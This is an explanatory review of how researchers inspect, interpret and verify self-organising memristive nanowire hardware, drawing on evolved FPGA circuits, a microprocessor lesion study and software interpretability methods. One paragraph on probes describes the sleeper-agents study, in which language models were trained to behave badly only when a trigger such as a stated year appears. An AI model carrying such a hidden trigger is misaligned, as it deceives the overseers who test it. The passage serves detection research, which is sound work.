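# Interpreting and Overseeing Brain-Like Hardware That Organises Itself

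## Self-organising hardware and what interpretability asks of a machine

Self-organising hardware is computing hardware in which a physical process, rather than a designer, determines some or all of the wiring. *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems* (Caravelli, Milano and colleagues, 2025) reviews one large family of such hardware, made of very thin metal wires or metal particles that settle at random on a surface and make electrical contact where they meet. These networks transform signals passing from one electrode to another, and laboratories have used the transformed signals to classify images and sounds and to predict time series. Two samples made by the same recipe have different wiring, and the connections in each also change while current flows.

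Most such devices are neuromorphic, meaning they are modelled on features of the brain, and they appeal partly because they might compute with far less energy than conventional chips. Anyone who puts a computer to serious use will want to know what state it is in, why it gives the answers it does and what it will do next. For software neural networks, interpretability research tries to explain why they give the answers they do. This research developed on conventional chips and relies on conveniences of those chips that a self-organised mesh may lack.

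### A chip with a plan and a mesh without one

Large neural networks usually run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations in parallel. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural computing, describes such networks as not depending in any essential way on the physics of the substrate, the material that does the computing. The network is a list of numbers and a program, and another chip with the same numbers and program will give the same answers to within rounding error. In a nanowire network, by contrast, the computation is the physical behaviour of a random mesh of thin metal wires.

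Engineers know the layout of a GPU down to the transistor, but training, not a designer, sets the weights of the software network that runs on it (the numbers that fix how strongly one unit acts on another). Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, quotes a favourite saying of his co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". The result is still fully recorded, because every weight sits at a known address and people wrote the program that combines the weights. In a nanowire network, physical processes determine both the wiring diagram and the connection strengths without leaving a record of either.

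A GPU keeps its weights in memory and fetches them for each calculation. In the mesh, the conductance of a contact (how easily current passes) both stores the value and acts on the signal, so there is no separate memory whose contents an engineer could print out. Reading a digital weight twice gives the same bits, whereas a conductance is a continuous, analogue quantity that an instrument can only estimate. The mesh also changes with use, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed. Caravelli and colleagues distinguish reweighting, in which an existing contact changes its conductance, from rewiring, in which a wire breaks down under a strong current and a new connection forms across the gap.

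### Memristive junctions and reservoirs

The contacts in these meshes are memristive junctions: contacts whose resistance depends on the signals that have passed through them. Caravelli and colleagues give the general description as a pair of equations:

dx/dt = F(x, u)

y = H(x, u) u

Here u is the input, a voltage or a current, y is the output, and x is the internal state, meaning the physical condition of the junction at that moment. If u is a voltage, H is the conductance, and the second equation is Ohm's law with a conductance that can vary. The first equation determines how it varies by setting how fast the state changes, given the present state and input. Two junctions under the same voltage can therefore pass different currents because their pasts differ.

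In a silver nanowire junction, x describes a silver filament that grows through the thin insulating layer between the two wires. A voltage drives silver ions across the layer, and they turn back into metal on the far side to form the filament. As the filament grows, it carries current more easily. Without the voltage, it dissolves over milliseconds to seconds.

The voltage across each junction in a mesh depends on the conductance of all the others because of Kirchhoff's laws (current into a point equals current out of it, and the voltages around any loop sum to zero). When one filament grows, currents shift throughout the mesh and other filaments start to grow or shrink, including some on paths that nobody stimulated. *Autonomous Chaotic Time Series Prediction using Physical Neuromorphic Networks* (2026) models such a network as a graph, with wires as nodes and junctions as edges. In the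 simulation, the voltage dropped below the threshold for decay after 1,000 seconds of input, and the network's conductance faded in about 0.4 seconds.

The usual way to get useful work out of such a device is reservoir computing. The experimenter leaves the mesh, or "reservoir", untrained, feeds signals in, measures the output at several electrodes, and trains only a simple readout layer to turn those measurements into an answer. To classify handwritten digits, for instance, the experimenter converts each image into a series of voltage pulses and trains the readout on the resulting voltages elsewhere in the mesh. A good reservoir has many internal dimensions, responds nonlinearly and has a fading memory, so its state depends on recent inputs but not distant ones. Caravelli and colleagues point out that the textbook description of the reservoir as fixed is only loosely true of nanowire networks,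 because their internal connections keep changing. An inspector could thus read the small trained readout easily, but would struggle to read the large untrained mesh that feeds it.

### Inspecting, interpreting, verifying

"Understanding the device" covers three tasks. Inspecting means finding out the device's current state, that is, which wires touch and what conductance each junction has. Interpreting means finding out what that state computes and why it leads to one answer and not another. Verifying means establishing what the device will do, or will never do, on untested inputs.

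Success at one of these does not ensure success at the others. Developers of language models, for instance, can inspect every number in a model and still cannot say how most of the numbers produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability for AI safety, also raises the possibility of a system that people could guarantee to be safe without understanding its mechanism. For example, a strict limit on what a device's output can switch on would hold whatever happened inside the device.

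### Four methods at work on software

A probe is a simple test for whether a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally on a given input, contain some piece of information. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024. The experimenters took pairs of short prompts in which the model answers yes or no to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?". They averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction u. A new input with activations h is scored by the inner product ⟨h, u⟩. A randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time, although the prompts used to build the probe contained neither the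 trigger nor the bad behaviour. The probe detects the information but doesn't show whether or how the model uses it.

Ablation tests for use. The experimenter disables one part and sees what changes, as neuroscientists do with lesions. Take the sequence A B C A B, which a language model should continue with C. In small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), researchers traced this skill to two kinds of attention head, components that carry information between positions in a text. One kind marks each position with the item before it, and the other, the induction head, uses those marks to find what followed B last time. Ablating the induction heads damages the ability to pick up patterns from earlier in the text. Barez and colleagues express the result as a necessity score,

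necessity = 1 − (performance with the part ablated) / (performance intact),

and recommend ablating random parts of the same size for comparison, since almost any damage does some harm.

Activation patching is more delicate: it copies an internal value from one run of the network into another. Suppose one prompt reads "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Anna". In a second prompt Anna does the giving, and the natural next word is "Ben". The experimenter runs both, takes the output of one attention head from the second run and inserts it into the first. If the prediction flips to "Ben", that head carries information about who is giving. With M as a measure of the answer, say the model's preference for "Ben", the recovered share is

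(M patched − M first) / (M second − M first).

A value near 1 means that this head accounts for most of the difference between the runs. The ratio is unreliable when the runs hardly differ, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is that single neurons in a language model seldom represent single things. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method. Researchers train a small extra network to reproduce one layer's activations through a middle layer much larger than the layer under study. Training allows only a few middle units to be active at a time, so that the network cannot simply copy its input. Each unit then tends to respond to one recurring pattern, or feature. The researcher reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly, proposes a label, such as a breed of dog, and checks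 it by increasing the feature's activation and observing what the model writes.

### Six access conditions

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah listed the ways his work on artificial networks was easier than a neuroscientist's. His list and the four methods point to six things, here called the access conditions, that researchers take for granted when they interpret networks in software.

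1. Read every internal value. The probe uses all the activations of a layer, and the sparse autoencoder uses them over a huge number of inputs. A nanowire mesh has electrodes at some points only, and its users cannot address single junctions.

2. Read without disturbing. Copying a number out of a GPU's memory leaves the number as it was. In the junction equations, any measurement of y requires an input u, and u also enters dx/dt. A weak reading voltage may keep the disturbance small, but the equations do not promise that it is zero.

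3. Freeze. A probe built from yesterday's activations works today only if the network has not changed overnight. Olah notes that one can go back and record again from exactly the same neurons. A network whose stored conductance fades in 0.4 seconds allows no such return.

4. Copy. With a copy, an experimenter can damage one network and keep the other intact, and a second laboratory can check the result. Everyone who studies the image-recognition network InceptionV1 can look up unit 4c:447 and find the same car detector. No two nanowire networks have the same wiring.

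5. Repeat a run exactly. Patching credits the difference between two runs to one value, which is sound only if the runs would have matched without the patch. Filaments form and break partly at random.

6. Change one value alone. Ablation and patching alter one component, leave everything computed before it untouched and follow the effects forward. In a mesh under Kirchhoff's laws there is no "before": a change at one junction shifts voltages everywhere at once.

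Inspecting depends mostly on conditions 1 and 2. Interpreting by experiment also needs the last three. Verifying depends on condition 3, because a verdict about future behaviour no longer holds once the device changes. Machines can meet each condition to different degrees, and software does not meet them perfectly either. Many current language models send each input through only a few of their many "expert" subnetworks. Barez and colleagues warn that patching a value in such a model can change which experts are used later, which obscures the effect the experimenter wanted to measure.

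### How far the methods reach in software

Language models meet all six conditions, but researchers still cannot explain them. They have made real progress. By mid-2024, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters, and several groups have since traced circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a particular behaviour. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks. An explanation of one behaviour also does not extend to others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that knowing why a model copies a name in one family of prompts does not explain why it answers factual questions or refuses unsafe requests.

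The survey by Barez and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion about a wider body of work. Methods that need little computation, such as probes, give a coarse picture. Tracing circuits gives more detail but can take more computation than is practical for the largest models. Tools that work on familiar inputs can become less reliable on unfamiliar ones. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the network and may contain features that the network lacks or miss some that it has, so failing to find a "deception circuit" in the autoencoder proves little about the network. The field has no agreed measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, and the survey calls the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

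Nearly all of this evidence comes from transformers. Researchers have adapted some of the tools to recurrent networks, which update a hidden state as they go, but with mixed success, and how such networks store and revise information remains an open question. A nanowire mesh, with its loops and fading memory, looks more like a recurrent network than a transformer. So even a mesh that somehow met all six conditions would start with a weaker base of evidence and tools than language models have. Researchers can inspect language models completely, but so far they can interpret them only in part and verify very little.

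### The question as Rager and Webster put it

In *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, Rager and Webster (2023) asked whether AI safety research should widen its scope to include such devices. They first posted the text on the online forum LessWrong in December 2022 and released it as a paper the following month. In the forum version, they wrote that they were "not aware of active research" on the interpretability of AI at the hardware level. The paper omits that sentence but has a narrower one about computing with spikes (brief pulses whose timing carries information). Neither sentence rests on a systematic literature search, so both are best read as reports of what Rager and Webster knew at the time.

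Their first concern was interpretability. Reservoir computing treats the random mesh as a black box inside a larger system, which makes the whole system hard to audit. They also worried that if general abilities emerge when simple systems grow large, as they have in software, a cheap and scalable substrate could bring the same risk to hardware that safety researchers do not study. They thought the dominance of short-term memory in nanowire networks limited this risk, and said they would be more concerned if researchers developed long-term memory and control over plasticity (activity-driven change in the connections). Manufacture was another concern, because nanowire networks can be made by casting a drop of suspended wires onto an insulating surface, without the clean rooms that chip-making needs. If kits for this reached hobbyists, governments would find it harder to monitor who was building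 what. Finally, they expected commercial funding to favour capability over safety, and noted that a 97-page review of neuromorphic computing had only one paragraph on misaligned AI.

Their numbers support the worry about scale less strongly than their wording does. They call this hardware's physical scalability "already comparable" to that of modern GPUs. In their table, the densities are within a factor of seven (10⁷ nodes per square millimetre against 6.6 × 10⁷ for an Nvidia A100), but the A100 has 5.42 × 10¹⁰ nodes, over 300 times as many as the nanowire device's 1.6 × 10⁸. They calculated the hundredfold advantage in energy per operation from measurements of single 10-millisecond pulses and a conversion rate from one digit-recognition benchmark.

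Rager and Webster list four objections to their own case. The hardware may develop too slowly to matter. Conventional computers may be able to simulate it, which would make separate safety work unnecessary. Experiments had not yet shown the adaptive, live reorganisation that worried them most, so the research might not be worth the effort. And manufacture may need specialised laboratories after all, which would keep amateurs from making the devices.

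They reply to the last of these objections that molecular biology techniques also began in elite laboratories and later spread through kits, but this shows only that such a spread is possible. The objection about reorganisation has since lost some force. Caravelli and colleagues describe experiments in which patterns of stimulation left long-lasting traces in nanowire networks, which is close to the long-term memory that Rager and Webster named as a warning sign.

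Rager later drew a calmer conclusion. In an undated summary on his website, under the paper's title, *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, he writes that advanced AI is less likely to emerge from nanowire devices than from conventional architectures, because investment in standard designs is high and the manufacturing problems remain unsolved. He expects neuromorphic devices to be the first choice for specialised "edge" devices, small machines that process data where they collect it, because they use little energy. Caravelli and colleagues see the same market, including robotics, sensing and personalised healthcare, with the device continuing to learn in use. If that forecast is right, people inspecting such hardware are more likely to be investigating a fault, such as a medical sensor that has stopped raising the alarm, than guarding against a superhuman machine.

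## Two early tests: an evolved circuit and a fully mapped microprocessor

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used a computer program to evolve a circuit on a standard type of chip by trial and selection, and then tried to find out how it worked. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes it as the first circuit evolved directly on such a chip. The circuit, which nobody had designed, was difficult to explain and depends on physical effects that its wiring diagram leaves out. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the standard methods of neuroscience to try to recover the design of a commercial processor that engineers understand completely. The methods did not explain the processor, even though its wiring diagram is complete and a simulator supplies every internal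 value.

### Evolving a tone discriminator

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose user sets its circuit by writing bits into its memory. This one had 64 × 64 cells, and he used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours. It can compute a simple logic function of the signals it receives, and it can also pass a signal straight from one neighbour to another. A string of 1,800 bits configures the whole corner.

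The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock, or a resistor and capacitor to time the waves, would have made this easy, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every millisecond or tenth of a millisecond. The hundred cells had to time intervals roughly 100,000 times longer than their own delays, which many people thought impossible.

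The evolutionary loop ran as follows.

1. The program generates 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It resets the chip and writes one string into the chip's memory, which turns the string into a real circuit.
3. A tone generator plays ten half-second bursts, five at each frequency, in a random order. An integrator adds up the output voltage over each burst.
4. The program calculates a fitness score from the ten readings, then repeats steps 2 to 4 for the other strings.
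5. It copies the best string unchanged into the next generation. For the other 49 places it picks parents by rank, so that the best string can expect twice as many offspring as the middle one. With probability 0.7 it splices two parents together at a random point, and it then flips an average of 2.7 bits per string.
6. The new generation goes back to step 2.

Apart from a constant factor, the score is

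fitness = | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |.

The absolute value means that either tone may produce the high output. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal, and Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that only copied its input to its output would score zero. When he set both to 1, small errors in the integration gave such circuits a slight advantage and the search got stuck on them. An earlier scoring rule, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, also failed because it did not reward small improvements. The score did not reward a tidy layout or a circuit that a person could follow.

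The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best one was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,100 it held the output almost steady for the 1 kHz wave while still copying the 10 kHz one. Later circuits lost this behaviour, and by generation 2,550 the oscilloscope showed waveforms that "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". At generation 3,500 the output looked right, and the last occasional spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the program run to generation 5,000 and analysed the best circuit from that generation. The run took two to three weeks, most of it spent testing each circuit for five seconds.

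A logic gate is an analogue device, a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output usually ends up fully high or fully low. Designers can treat that output as a one or a zero as long as they follow certain rules, chiefly that feedback may act only at set moments, after the voltages have settled. The evolutionary program did not follow these rules, so the gates' analogue behaviour produced the odd waveforms.

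### Cells with no wire to the output

Thompson first traced on paper every path by which a cell could influence the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. He then used what interpretability researchers call ablation. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its function to a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. It kept the clamp if performance held up and released the cell if not. Repeating this gave the largest set of cells he could disable together without harm, leaving 32 working cells.

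The tracing had eliminated some of the 32 cells because no connected path led from them to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. Clamping most of them had only small effects, such as stray pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. But clamping one cell's function severely degraded the circuit, even though that function's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their immediate neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a diagram of the connections between cells.

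The automatic clamping search also missed the influence of several cells in one corner. Clamping each one reduced performance too little for the test to detect, but the combined loss was obvious once the program had clamped them all. Thompson had to check these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each clamp. Ablating parts one at a time can thus miss parts that matter together, as it did in this circuit of only a hundred cells.

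### The same bits on different silicon

If the circuit relied on such local effects, the same configuration might fail elsewhere. Thompson therefore loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations in the new region restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit again lost some fitness, while another member worked perfectly. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model, so copying all 1,800 bits does not reproduce the behaviour exactly.

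The circuit's behaviour also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and over that range the final circuit worked perfectly. It gave a steady 5 volts for any wave above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, a comfortable margin for the 1 kHz and 10 kHz test tones. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Heating and cooling shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. When hot, the circuit sometimes dropped to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone, and when cold, it sometimes jumped to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone.

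These failures are mild, but they show how narrow a successful test can be. The result held for one patch of silicon over a range of about ten degrees. To widen those conditions, Thompson proposed scoring every candidate circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He thought evolution would then produce general circuits more easily than specialised ones, though he said success was not certain.

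### What Thompson and Layzell could explain

Thompson later returned to the circuit with Paul Layzell. They began by assuming that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, although they knew this could not be entirely right. The assumption let them draw a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. Parts A and B contain feedback loops. A high input voltage forces certain gates to a fixed output whatever their other inputs are, which breaks every loop in A and B. Both parts settle within 20 nanoseconds and do not change until the input drops. Part C is built around another loop, which holds the circuit's output steady.

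The high pulses of a square wave last 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit measures the length of these pulses. The output takes the correct level within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse. But according to the diagram, A and B are static during nearly the whole pulse, and the output showed that C is static too, so the circuit apparently timed the pulse while nothing in it was changing.

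They checked this in several ways. The chip uses more power when its internal voltages switch, and during the pulse its power consumption fell back to the resting level. They routed internal signals to the outside pins, one at a time, and saw no activity in any loop. The extra connection sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working, so they could rely only on measurements taken while it still told pulses apart. They also built a detector from two spare cells to catch any circulating signals too brief to see at a pin, and it caught none. Finally, they simulated the circuit digitally with many different delays and stray capacitances, and rebuilt it from separate small chips. Neither version could tell the tones apart.

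Thompson and Layzell found a further clue in the circuit's first ancestor that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits have the same logic diagram and differ only in details such as which neighbour supplies an input that a cell does not use.

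From this evidence they worked out most of the mechanism. The length of a pulse slightly changes the starting condition of part A. When the pulse ends and the loops become active again, that change alters A's first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation, and parts B and C turn the difference into a steady output. They understood this second stage well enough to simulate it. The mechanism also explains how cells with no path to the output can still affect it. These cells all lie on or next to the signal route from A to B and C, where small delays are critical, and changing those delays in the simulation had much the same effect as tampering with the cells.

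In the first stage, some physical quantity records the length of the pulse, but Thompson and Layzell could not identify it. They ruled out circulating signals, gates hovering between 0 and 1, and heating of the chip by its own current. They guessed that it was a stray capacitance that slowly charges or discharges.

Even so, Thompson and Layzell could say something about the circuit's long-term behaviour. A five-second test cannot rule out a sudden change in behaviour after a long period of normal operation, which can happen even in simple systems with feedback. They judged such a failure highly unlikely because every high pulse returns all the gates to the same logic state. This verification is useful, though it rests on a partial explanation. It doesn't rule out failures caused by a change in temperature. It also covers only the logic states, and the circuit evidently records the pulse length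 in some other way.

Other evolved circuits have been just as hard to explain. In 2002 Bird and Layzell summarised an experiment in evolving oscillators, circuits that generate a repeating signal. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), they reported that later analysis often could not explain even the designs that followed the rules.

### A processor studied as if it were a brain

Thompson and Layzell could not always read a signal without disturbing it, and their diagram left out something essential. Jonas and Kording avoided both problems by studying the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An almost identical version ran the Atari game console. The Visual6502 project had already removed the packaging from several of these chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect.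 The simulator built from that map is accurate enough to run the original games. It gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it satisfies all six access conditions.

Jonas and Kording used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. The recordings show only the games starting up. There was no player, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the game controls.

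The correct explanation of how a processor works is in any textbook on computer architecture. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction may move numbers between small stores called registers, or add two numbers in an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked how much of this hierarchy each method would recover.

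The researchers first analysed the wiring, using an algorithm that groups parts by their pattern of connections. It sorted the transistors in one region into several groups, including one that stores digital state and others that mostly invert signals. These groups correspond to real differences in role, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and a list of roles falls far short of explaining how the processor computes.

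Jonas and Kording then lesioned the chip by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Lesioning any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and lesioning any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors in the last group belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and presumably one game needed some operation during start-up that the others did not. But on the necessity score used for language models, a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong would get the maximum of 1 for that game and 0 for the others, which could lead someone to mistake it for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

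Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's firing rate against some feature of what an animal sees, and call the result a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike" and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors showed strong tuning. They display five of these, none of which has a direct role in setting pixel brightness. The curves probably reflect differences between stages of the game. Probes in software can mislead in the same way.

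To study correlations, they checked which of 64 transistors switched at the same time. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent failed badly at predicting how often many of them switched together. Real neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation, and neuroscientists often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. But the processor produces this pattern from very simple interactions, so the pattern reveals little about the underlying interactions.

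Averaging the activity over regions of the chip, as a brain scan does, gave rhythms that resembled brain recordings but were a by-product of the computation. A method called Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the activity of another, did somewhat better. It correctly showed that the decoder influenced the status bits and that the registers influenced the accumulator, a register that holds results. But it also found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

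Dimensionality reduction, which approximates thousands of signals as mixtures of a few underlying ones, was the only method that used all the transistors at once. If X is the table of every transistor's activity over time, the method searches for two much smaller tables W and H, with no negative entries, whose product WH is as close as possible to X. Jonas and Kording used six underlying signals, because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six matched the two phases of the processor's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method had found real variables, but knowing only that the chip has a clock and reads and writes memory does not explain how it runs a program.

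### The replies

Neuroscientists disagreed about how much this proved. When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience told him he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told the magazine that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading", because brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, respond variably to the same situation, and change their connections as they learn. Above all, he argued, a processor runs any program it is given, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic, saying the paper expressed something that most thoughtful people believed but had not said out loud.

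Sejnowski's last point weakens the lesion experiment in particular. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the program in memory, so the difference does not lie in the processor's transistors. Lesions might be more informative in a brain or a nanowire network, neither of which has a separate program. The other differences mostly favour Jonas and Kording, who argue that the chip should have been the easier subject. It is small, behaves the same way every time, and has one kind of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. Spare circuits would make lesions harder to interpret, since damage to an important part might have no visible effect.

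Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues offer a more constructive criticism in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*. They accept the result but blame the study's design. The processor ran ten seconds of a game with nobody playing, which hardly counts as behaviour, and none of the analyses tested a hypothesis about what the processor has to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would start with how the game's figures move, how the score changes, and what happens when the player moves the joystick. She would then ask how the chip does each of these things, and only after that look for the parts responsible.

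Krakauer and colleagues give an example of this from biology, though they did not try it on the processor. A barn owl can locate a sound in the dark. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that this could be done from the tiny difference in the sound's arrival time at the two ears, by passing the signals along delay lines to detectors that respond when two signals arrive together. Physiologists then knew what to look for, and over the following decades they found much of it in the owl's brain. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm. A hypothesis about the task can therefore guide the search, but experimenters still have to check which mechanism a particular animal or device uses.

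Jonas and Kording similarly write that lesions would be more informative if the experimenter controlled which code the processor was running, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. Anyone who already suspected that the chip contained adders could have searched for them. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that an engineer might be satisfied with testing each module in turn and combining the results with the wiring diagram. But this requires knowing what the modules are, and nobody knows whether the brain is divided into modules.

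An earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, partly anticipated the study. In it, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and concludes that the video card is necessary for video. Later papers have mostly proposed further tests of this kind. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) calls checking one's methods on a fully known system a "seminal principle" and recommends it for research on tinnitus. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes artificial networks as the test subject. It also gives a reason for caution about subjects like the 6502. Researchers who develop methods on systems they already understand may end up with methods that find only the simple kinds of explanation they expect.

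### Better access, poorer explanation

Thompson and Layzell had much worse access to their circuit than Jonas and Kording had to their processor, but they explained more. They could read only one internal signal at a time, and doing so sometimes broke the circuit. But they had a precise question, which was where the circuit stores the length of a pulse, and each measurement was meant to rule out one answer. Jonas and Kording could read everything, and applied general-purpose methods without a hypothesis about the processor. This contrast fits what Jonas and Kording's critics said, but the two studies also differed in other important ways. Thompson and Layzell's circuit had 32 working cells and a single task, while the processor had 3,510 transistors and could run any program. Jonas and Kording also deliberately set aside what they knew about the chip, because they were testing the methods.

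A simulation built from the 6502's wiring runs the games, so the wiring diagram contains everything that matters to the computation. Simulating the evolved circuit from its diagram failed, which was among the best evidence that the diagram was incomplete. For hardware that organises itself, building a simulation from a map of the wiring is a useful test of the map. If the simulation works, its builders will still have to explain how the device computes, as Jonas and Kording had to.

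## Silver nanowire networks: mapping the wiring and the stored state

Simulating a device from its wiring diagram is a good test of the diagram, but a silver nanowire network's diagram has to be made first. An inspector would want to know which wires touch and how well each contact conducts at a given moment. Researchers have mapped both approximately. They made the wiring maps from photographs, and these probably include many contacts that do not exist. They made the conductance maps from electrical measurements at the sample's edge, with only about one independent measurement per million junctions.

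### How a network forms and changes

Making a network takes little equipment. In *Self-organizing memristive nanowire networks with structural plasticity emulate biological neuronal circuits*, Milano, Pedretti and colleagues (2019) started with a commercial suspension of silver wires in alcohol, each about 115 nanometres thick and 20 to 50 micrometres long. They let a drop dry on an insulating surface, where the wires settled at random and crossed at about a million points per square millimetre, then deposited gold electrodes on top through a mask. Every wire has a polymer coat 1 to 2 nanometres thick, left over from the process that grows the wires. The junctions' memory depends on this coat, although it is a nuisance when such wires are used for transparent electrodes because it raises the resistance.

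A junction switches on when silver filaments grow through this coat. Caravelli and colleagues cite evidence that the filaments are only atoms wide. The conductance of a junction can settle at whole multiples of 2e²/h (e is the charge of an electron and h is Planck's constant), the natural unit for such a narrow channel. Without the voltage, a filament tends to break up because this reduces its surface energy. How long it lasts depends on the stimulation it has received, according to *Self-organizing neuromorphic nanowire networks as stochastic dynamical systems* (2025).

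Milano, Pedretti and colleagues attached contacts to individual junctions, where two wires cross. Some junctions conducted well from the start, presumably because the metal cores already touched, while others had a high resistance. A high-resistance junction switched on under a voltage and then returned to its original state on its own. So even in an unused network, we can't tell much about how well a junction conducts just from knowing that its wires touch.

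This growth and decay of filaments is reweighting. Rewiring begins when a single wire breaks, at a power of about 20 milliwatts, and leaves a needle-shaped gap. Once a filament bridges this gap, the gap works as a new memristive junction. In the experiment, the gap kept its state after the voltage was removed, unlike the crossing. On a wiring diagram with wires as nodes, the break splits one node into two, and the bridged gap is a new edge between them.

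A wiring diagram based on a photograph of a new network may be wrong after the first voltage sweep. In the 2019 experiments, that sweep typically made the network less conductive, which Milano and colleagues attributed to wires breaking along the original path. The conductances are even less stable than the wiring. Under a constant 0.3 volts, too little to switch the network on, the current kept jumping in small steps as the connections reorganised.

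### Tracing wires in a photograph

In *Nanowire networks' interconnection graphs from their photomicrographs*, Tau Anzoátegui, Diaz Schneider and colleagues (2026) set out to extract wiring diagrams that a simulator could use. Most simulations of nanowire networks generate the wires at random, so their results can be compared with a real sample only qualitatively. The team deposited wires about 70 micrometres long between two silver electrodes 1 millimetre apart and photographed them through an optical microscope. Their software then processes the photographs to extract the wiring diagram.

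1. It stitches the photographs into one image of the whole network and locates the electrodes.
2. It converts the image to black and white, and removes isolated white specks and small black holes.
3. It thins every wire to a line one pixel wide.
4. It marks each point where two lines cross.
5. It builds a graph in which the segments of wire between crossings are the nodes and the crossings supply the edges.

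The sparsest of three samples gave a graph of 26,222 nodes and 41,941 edges. The two denser ones had 66,435 nodes with 121,217 edges, and 77,477 nodes with 139,293 edges. The average number of connections per node ranged from 3.2 to 3.65 across the samples. A long wire with many crossings becomes many segments, so the number of nodes does not equal the number of wires.

The team compared these graphs with standard types of network. Most nodes had a moderate number of connections, as in a small-world network, where tight clusters are linked by short routes. But the nodes also fell into communities with sparser links between them, as in a modular network. These findings describe the photographs, though, and wires can appear to touch in a photograph when they don't.

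Seen from above, a wire that rests on another looks the same as one that passes over it with a gap. Views from different angles could in principle tell them apart, but the gap may be too small for visible light to resolve. The graphs therefore contain too many edges, and nobody knows how many are false.

To see how much this matters, Tau Anzoátegui and colleagues deleted each edge with probability p and recalculated two measures. The clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are connected to each other, averaged over all nodes, fell steadily as p rose and then flattened out towards zero. Path length, the average number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes, rose because deleting edges removes shortcuts. Once enough edges were gone, the graph split into separate pieces and no route led from one electrode to the other.

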